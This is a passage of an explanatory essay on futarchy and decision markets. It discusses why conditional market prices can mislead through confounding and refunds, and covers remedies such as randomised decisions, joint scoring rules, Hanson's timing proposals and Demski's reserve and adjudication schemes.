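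To reduce the risk, the commenter would also run an ordinary decision market, but use only the policy market to choose. The comment doesn't give a formula, but a standard one starts with the decision market's forecast as the estimated loss. When the government tries the policy, the formula adds the error (actual loss minus forecast) divided by the probability of that choice. If the forecast for B is correct, the estimate is 0.5 in every round, without noise. If a manipulator pushes the forecast up to 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 in nine rounds out of ten and 0.9 + (0.5 − 0.9)/0.1 = −3.1 in the tenth. The long-run average is still 0.5, so the manipulator has only added noise.

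The commenter suspected that one could prove an optimality theorem along these lines. Any such theorem would concern averages over many rounds, so it would give little assurance to a government that has to decide once whether to go to war.

### Models in place of outcomes

Demski preferred to deal with the exploit through adjudication, as he had with extinction. In his reply to the commenter, he suggested that competing computer models could settle the bets. A person who claims that something threatens humanity would have to supply a plausible model in which the disaster happens, and a person who disagrees would have to supply one in which it doesn't. A model would count as plausible if it were a fairly short program that fit the data so far.

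This could also protect the tram. Its opponent could no longer count on a refund, because a model of the town's economy might show that the tram would have been harmless, in which case the opponent would lose the bet. Demski says only that this could partly settle such claims, and he hadn't thought through how it would work. The main difficulty is that many short programs can fit the same history but give different predictions about something that has never been tried, so somebody would still have to choose between them.

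Demski didn't intend the proposal to help with logical counterfactuals. We can model a town with a tram and a town without one, since both are possible. But if an agent is a fixed program that takes the $5, then "this program takes the $10" is mathematically false, like a wrong answer to a sum. It isn't clear what a model of a world where it is true should contain. In an earlier post, Demski assumed that a logical inductor was given the right answers to such questions, and he says that relying on adjudication likewise leaves the problem for someone else to solve.

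### Testing promises

Demski later worked on a theory that avoids the question. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that holds an auction before each decision. The bidders are programs, called hypotheses, that each recommend an option and promise a reward for it. Each hypothesis bids the amount it promises, up to its total wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward the agent actually gets. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so even one that has lost everything will eventually be able to bid again.

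In the $5 and $10 problem, a hypothesis that promises a reward of 0 for taking the $10 loses the auction, so it has no influence. A hypothesis that promises 1 for taking the $10 accumulates its allowance until it can bid slightly more than 0.5, the most that a hypothesis recommending the $5 can accurately promise. It wins, receives 1, and soon has enough to bid the full 1. A hypothesis can therefore influence the agent only by promising a high reward, and the agent tests that promise by taking the recommended action.

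The theory never assigns a reward to an option that the agent didn't take. This lets it handle a decision that ordinary reasoning can't settle. The first option gives a reward of 0.5, and the second gives 1 if the agent chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always want to switch. In the auction, any hypothesis that predicts more than 0.5 for the second option gets 0 whenever the agent follows it, so the agent learns to take the first option almost always.

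Oesterheld and his co-authors also object to minimising regret, the standard used for algorithms like EXP3. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent gets and the reward from the best option. In another version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always chooses the first option gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have given it 1. If it always chooses the second option, it has no regret but gets only 0.25, so minimising regret would reduce its reward by two-thirds. They also think it implausible that rationality should require agents to randomise.

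Their agent learns to make the better choice in Newcomb's problem, but the theorem behind this applies when choosing an option reliably brings the reward. In Garrabrant's variant, an agent known for taking the $10 gets only 6 if it takes the $5 once, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will learn the better habit.

The auction seems to solve the problem of the untaken $10, and *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* credits Oesterheld with the solution. But the theory covers only decisions that the agent can judge one at a time, and the post shows why longer plans are harder. Suppose a plan pays 15 or 5 on the toss of a coin, so a bidder should be willing to pay 10 for it. If the rules force the plan's owner to sell to a higher bidder, a rival can wait for the toss and offer 11 if it comes up heads. The first bidder then gets 11 or 5, an average of 8, and may lose the original auction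 to a plan worth 9. If the rules don't force a sale, a bidder who starts rich can hold on to long plans and keep everyone else out.

### Traders in pairs

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, instead uses competition to remove one reason for lying about an option. Suppose you want a good outcome, which has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. You pay an expert by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. An honest expert expects a score of −0.69, because you choose the first action. An expert who falsely gives the first action a 20% chance expects −0.56, because you choose the second action, which is easier to predict, and you never discover the lie because you don't try the first.

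Hudson would hire two experts who both know the true probabilities, and pay each one their own score minus the other's. Steering you to the more predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither expert gains from it. Hudson also has you believe the more favourable forecast for each action, so that one pessimist can't block it. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium you choose the best action and both experts are honest about it. They may still lie about the actions you don't take, though they gain nothing by doing so.

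In the discussion of *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a commenter asked whether duplicating each trader in a logical inductor and making the two copies compete would fix the futarchy exploit. Hudson thought this would work with minor changes. The commenter then objected that it would solve only half the problem. A trader would no longer gain by steering the agent towards predictable outcomes, but might still care about the outcome for other reasons. More importantly, nothing would make the prices for untaken actions accurate. Those prices would be left over from when the market was less sure what the agent would do. The commenter expected them to be fairly reasonable, but they wouldn't have to be. I think the objection is correct, since Hudson's own theorem guarantees no more than this.

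The same commenter wanted to use the idea to repair *FixDT*, a decision theory that Demski described in November 2023. In FixDT, an agent's beliefs about its own actions can make themselves true, and the agent chooses the best of these self-fulfilling beliefs. To choose well, it needs to know what would have happened if it had adopted the beliefs it rejects.

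## Why can decision market prices mislead, and does the post offer a cure?

Decision market prices show how outcomes correlate with decisions, which can differ from what the decisions cause. Organisers can shrink this gap by setting the decision time in advance, and can close it by making some decisions at random. "Futarchy Fix" proposes neither remedy, and the deposits and loans Demski does propose change how much money traders put down without correcting the misleading prices.

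### An election that changes nothing

In his 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, Anders_H imagines American voters choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush while Kim Jong-un, who hates Clinton, talks of a nuclear attack. The voters set up a market to find out whether electing her would make an attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and everyone knows that in each of them, the choice of president doesn't affect whether an attack happens. The table shows the number of states of each type.

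| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim in power, attack | 1 | 1 |
| Kim in power, no attack | 1 | 1 |
| Kim overthrown, no attack | 1 | 2 |

An attack happens in one of the three states where Clinton wins and in one of the four where Bush wins. The market therefore puts the risk at 33% with Clinton and 25% with Bush, and voters who follow it elect Bush. But if someone imposed either candidate on all seven states, an attack would happen in two of them, a risk of 29% either way. Statisticians write the market's probability for Clinton as P(attack | Clinton) and the probability if she were imposed as P(attack | do(Clinton)). The two differ here because Kim stays in power in two of Clinton's three states but only two of Bush's four.

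One remedy is to run separate markets for worlds with and without Kim in power. The risk is 1/2 in the first and zero in the second, whoever wins. Weighting these by the chance of each world gives 1/2 × 4/7 + 0 × 3/7 = 2/7, the right answer. However, ten yes-or-no confounders would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, and nearly all of them would end in refunds. A commenter replied that the number of markets needn't grow so fast if few of the variables affect one another, though he wasn't sure how to get the right numbers out of a market. Traders may also disagree about what the confounders are.

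Anders_H's other remedy is for the government to commit to choosing the president by the market's prices alone. Kim's fate could then affect the choice only through the prices. Anders_H thought this would definitely work in theory, but Dynomight later showed that it can fail.

### Two coins

In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. When trading ends, the organisers flip the coin with the higher price and refund all bets on the other.

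Coin A is the better choice, but coin B is the better bet. If other traders discover that coin B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organisers will flip coin A, and anyone who bought coin B will get a refund. Write c for the chance of this cancellation if coin B always lands tails, and assume that the organisers are sure to flip it if it always lands heads. A buyer breaks even at the price u where

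u = 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × (c × u + (1 − c) × 0),

which gives

u = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c).

The price is 59¢ if nobody can discover the truth in time (c = 0) and $1 if somebody is certain to (c = 1). Coin B overtakes coin A once c passes about 4%.

In 2025 Bolton Bailey ran this as an actual market. The rules said coin B's nature would be revealed 24 hours before trading ended. Before that, coin B traded at 90¢, which by the formula implies an 84% chance of cancellation if it always landed tails. (Hanson assumes that the organisers are equally likely to flip the wrong coin in either case, which would make it 86%.) So the bias appeared as Dynomight had predicted. But this was a single play-money market, and coin B turned out to be the kind that always lands heads, so nobody saw the price crash or learned whether traders would have sold a worthless coin fast enough.

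Bailey's market also chose the right coin, because the news came before the decision. Dynomight then described a version that can choose the wrong one. Each day the organisers draw a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, they close the market at once, and if it is 2, they reveal the nature of coin B. Either event is equally likely to come first, so c is 1/2 and coin B trades at 74¢ until one of them happens. Half the time the market closes first, and the organisers flip coin B. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the market would still choose coin B if coin A landed heads 70% of the time.

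### Could different payouts fix it?

Dynomight has a theorem that organisers can't fix confounding in decision markets by changing the payout. The theorem covers any payout that is a function of what the trader paid, the final price and the outcome, as long as the organisers refund all bets when the final price is below some threshold.

Suppose two traders agree that the tram has a 50% chance of approval, and that unemployment will be low in 60% of the cases where the market approves it. They disagree about the cases where the market rejects it. One thinks the tram would have given a 60% chance of low unemployment there too, and the other thinks 20%. If the council simply imposed the tram, the first trader would expect a 60% chance and the second 40%. But every case they disagree about ends in a refund, so any payout function gives them the same expected profit from the same bid. They will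 bid the same amount, and the price can't reflect both of their beliefs. (Strictly, they must agree about the whole joint distribution of price and outcome when the bet stands. Dynomight first required only equal averages, and corrected this after a reader found the gap.)

The theorem shows only that a price can't always equal a trader's estimate of how a policy would do if imposed. As one commenter pointed out, a futarchy only needs the better policy to have the higher price, and a second market prices the alternative. The theorem also assumes that a low price always leads to refunds, which is false if the organisers sometimes choose at random.

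### The trader who tips the decision

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Dynomight that the bias should disappear at the price that decides the outcome. Suppose the organisers will flip a coin only if its contract ends above 50¢, and you think it has a 40% chance of heads. You can sensibly pay 45¢, because the flip will happen only if someone else pushes the price past 50¢, presumably with good reason. But the person who moves it from 49¢ to 51¢ can't rely on someone else's reasons, because their own bid triggers the flip. If you pushed the price past 50¢ by accident five minutes before closing, you should sell. On this view, unlikely options may be priced far too high, but nobody will bid an option into first place without believing in it.

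Soares conceded that a rich trader might buy a bad decision. Dynomight agreed that the argument holds for a trader who knows their bid is the last, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second to bid.

The market with a random closing date shows that Soares's argument works only if no important news can arrive between the bid and the decision. Suppose a trader pays 61¢ for coin B, moving it ahead of coin A. If the market closes first, the trader loses 2¢ on average. If the news comes first, the trader has a 59% chance of making 39¢ and otherwise gets a refund, for an average gain of 23¢. Overall, the trader expects to gain about 10¢ by pushing the decision towards the worse coin.

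### Hanson's remedies

Hanson agrees about the two coins and says it would be a mistake to take such prices at face value. He argues that decision selection bias arises only when traders set the price, then news arrives, and then someone decides, so he advises avoiding that sequence.

He illustrates the problem in *Decision Selection Bias* with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. To simplify his example, suppose the shares will be worth $100 if the executive goes, and either $60 or $130, with equal chances, if the executive stays. The average value if the executive stays is $95, so speculators who know only this would choose dismissal. But suppose the decision makers know whether it would be $60 or $130. They keep the executive only in the $130 case, so the contract conditional on staying trades at $130. The decision makers will choose well, but anyone who reads the prices as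 advice will think the executive should stay.

Hanson designed his example as a worst case, and found that the bias doesn't reverse the advice for most other patterns of uncertainty. A reader asked whether this assumes that nobody writes proposals to exploit the bias. That seems a fair worry in politics, where people choose what to propose.

One of Hanson's remedies is to announce the moment of decision just beforehand. If there is a 1% chance that someone will discover the truth about coin B in the time remaining, its price is too high by only a quarter of a cent. He would also pay more for information just before that moment, to draw out anything traders are holding back.

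If nobody knows when the decision should come, he would hold a market at each possible time, with "wait" as a third option. A contract on coin B would count only if the organisers flipped it now, so it would trade at 59¢. If they were sure to learn the truth tomorrow, waiting would be worth 0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84¢, so the contract on waiting would correctly have the highest price.

He would also let people with inside knowledge trade, which works better when prices determine the decision than when they are only advisory. In the tram example from the first section, where the council builds only if a large employer is coming, an insider who knows about the employer also knows that the council will build. That insider would gain nothing by correcting the no-tram price from 45¢ to 55¢, because the trade would be refunded.

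### Can a market create its own confounding?

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that these remedies fail because traders' beliefs can create a confounder. Its example is a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars and slightly reduce welfare. If traders think the market approves such projects only when the economy is strong, they will treat approval as evidence of a strong economy, and the contract conditional on approval will trade at a high price.

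Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, each equally likely, and the bull reduces it by 5. If the market approves the bull in 60% of good times and 40% of bad times, expected welfare is 75 given approval and 70 given rejection, so approval looks better even though the bull does harm.

The essay's model, however, assumes the link between approval and the economy rather than deriving it from the rule that the higher price wins. If the final prices are 75 for approval and 70 for rejection, the market approves the bull in good times and bad. Traders then can't infer anything about the economy from approval, so the approval contract should fall to 70, which is the overall average (75) minus the cost of the bull.

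But a belief about rejection can survive. If traders think that only a collapsing economy would lead to rejection, they may price that contract at 60. The bull wins, all bets on rejection are refunded, and the belief is never tested, much as in the futarchy exploit. A trader who knew better could profit by bidding up to 75 for the rejection contract, but would need a lot of money and would have to be sure that the others hadn't heard bad news. So a market can probably create its own confounding, but the essay doesn't establish its stronger claim that this would be the normal result.

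It acknowledges that its evidence from practice is slight. Ford once ran internal markets on whether proposed car features would interest customers if Ford tested them. Features with lower market prices did worse than those prices implied, perhaps because traders assumed that Ford would test only promising ones. But Ford may also have cancelled some of those bets instead of settling them at zero, which makes the result hard to interpret.

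### Deciding at random

Randomising works, as it does in a medical trial, because a random draw has no connection with Kim's fate or the state of the economy. The difficulty is paying traders correctly.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish on time. The market gives A a 60% chance and B an 80% chance. An expert who thinks A's true chance is 70% earns nothing by saying so, because the manager will still hire B. But if the expert raises A's figure to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast. Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no scoring rule prevents this kind of lying if the manager always picks the candidate with the best forecast.

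The solution that Chen and colleagues propose is to give every option some chance and divide each payment by the chance of the option chosen. Applied to the coins, suppose the organisers flip the coin with the higher price 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and that everyone learns the nature of coin B before trading ends. Someone who bought coin B earlier at price u expects

0.59 × 0.95 × (1 − u)/0.95 − 0.41 × 0.05 × u/0.05 = 0.59 − u.

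The chances of each flip cancel out, and coin B trades at 59¢. Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can give strict incentives for honesty unless every option has some chance of being chosen. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), traders don't need to know the chances, as long as they trust that none is zero.

This has two drawbacks. The organisers must sometimes choose an option they expect to be worse, and payments on unlikely options become very large. In the example, a buyer who paid 59¢ for a coin that always lands tails could lose $11.80. The organisers' worst-case loss grows in the same way, so their budget limits how rarely they can choose the worse option. If they have $20,000 and might owe $1,000 on either of two options before scaling, each option needs at least a 5% chance of being chosen. Chen and colleagues also doubt that a manager would hire the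 slower developer if the draw required it.

To limit the harm from randomizing, Hanson suggests rejecting at random about 5% of the proposals that the market would have accepted, since dropping a new policy usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. He expects this to give good estimates of outcomes under rejection, but not under adoption. A reader asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the tram example suggests that they would. Suppose the employer comes half the time. With 5% random rejections, the no-tram price rises only from 45¢ to 45.5¢, because most rejections are still ordinary ones. But a contract that counts only when a random draw overturns an approval would trade at 55¢, the same as the tram contract, correctly indicating that the tram has no effect.

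Bets that count only after a random draw are open to manipulation if the organisers don't scale the payments. The essay on parasitism gives the example of a bad contractor, Pork, Inc., bidding for government work. The bets count only 1% of the time, and otherwise officials pick the option with the higher price 80% of the time. Pork loses its bets only when the random draw selects it, 0.5% of the time, so it could afford to risk nearly 160 times the value of the contract. Scaling the payments would restore the full expected cost of manipulation, but honest traders would also have to put up 200 times as much money.

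Researchers have looked for ways to avoid randomising. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring experts on observable stand-ins for each option's consequences, so that the organisers can always choose the best option. The method depends on finding good stand-ins. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes decisions by prediction market as a hard problem in general. It also considers markets that settle bets without observing the outcome, and concludes that these are truthful only if all traders share the same prior beliefs.

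### Is the conditional price the right one after all?

Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, which suggests that the gap isn't always a fault. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Traders will pay far more for contracts conditional on taking one box, so a futarchy takes one box. Evidential decision theorists think this is correct, but causal decision theorists call it a mistake because the choice can't change what is already in the box.

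Anders_H says that evidential decision theory would choose Bush, and counts this against the theory. But the theory doesn't justify following the price in the market with a random closing date. When that market closes without any news about coin B, everyone knows this, and the chance of heads given that knowledge is 59%. The price of 74¢ includes the value of a refund that can no longer happen, so evidential and causal decision theory would both choose coin A.

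### Testing Demski's schemes

Suppose the organisers of the coin market adopt the reserve from "Futarchy Fix". A buyer of coin B puts down u plus a reserve R, and gets R back whatever happens. The break-even condition becomes

u + R = 0.59 × (1 + R) + 0.41 × (c × (u + R) + (1 − c) × R).

On the right-hand side, R has a total weight of 0.59 + 0.41c + 0.41(1 − c) = 1, so it cancels and the price is again 0.59/(1 − 0.41c). The same holds when R is negative, which makes the reserve a loan, as long as losers repay it. At 90¢, Demski's formula lends the buyer 80¢, which makes the mistaken bet easier to afford. Tying up money may discourage some traders, but they still wouldn't know how the coin would have landed.

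His suggestion that a trusted procedure should settle bets is more promising, though he offered it for bets about extinction and, in the comments, for the futarchy exploit. If a judge examined coin B after a cancelled flip and made its buyers pay when the coin was one that always lands tails, there would be no refunds, so c would be 0 and the price would be 59¢. A coin is easy to examine, but to settle bets on a tram that nobody built, the judge would need to know the tram's effect on jobs, which is what the council wanted to learn from the market.

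The policy market that a commenter proposed under the post comes closest to a cure, because it chooses policies at random and divides losses by the probability of the policy chosen. Suppose the tram has no effect on unemployment, and the employer comes in half the years. The tram's backers put in more money when they hear that the employer is coming, so the tram has a 90% chance of being chosen in those years and a 10% chance in the others. Unemployment is high 45% of the time with the employer and 55% without. A simple average is therefore 46% for years with a tram and 54% for years without one. Dividing by the probabilities brings both averages to 50%, which removes the tram's false advantage.

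*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) also combines decision markets with an algorithm for repeated choices and relies on a random decision rule. The correction needs many rounds, and it works only if the government follows the random draw. If the government overrules the draw whenever it has private information, the confounding returns.
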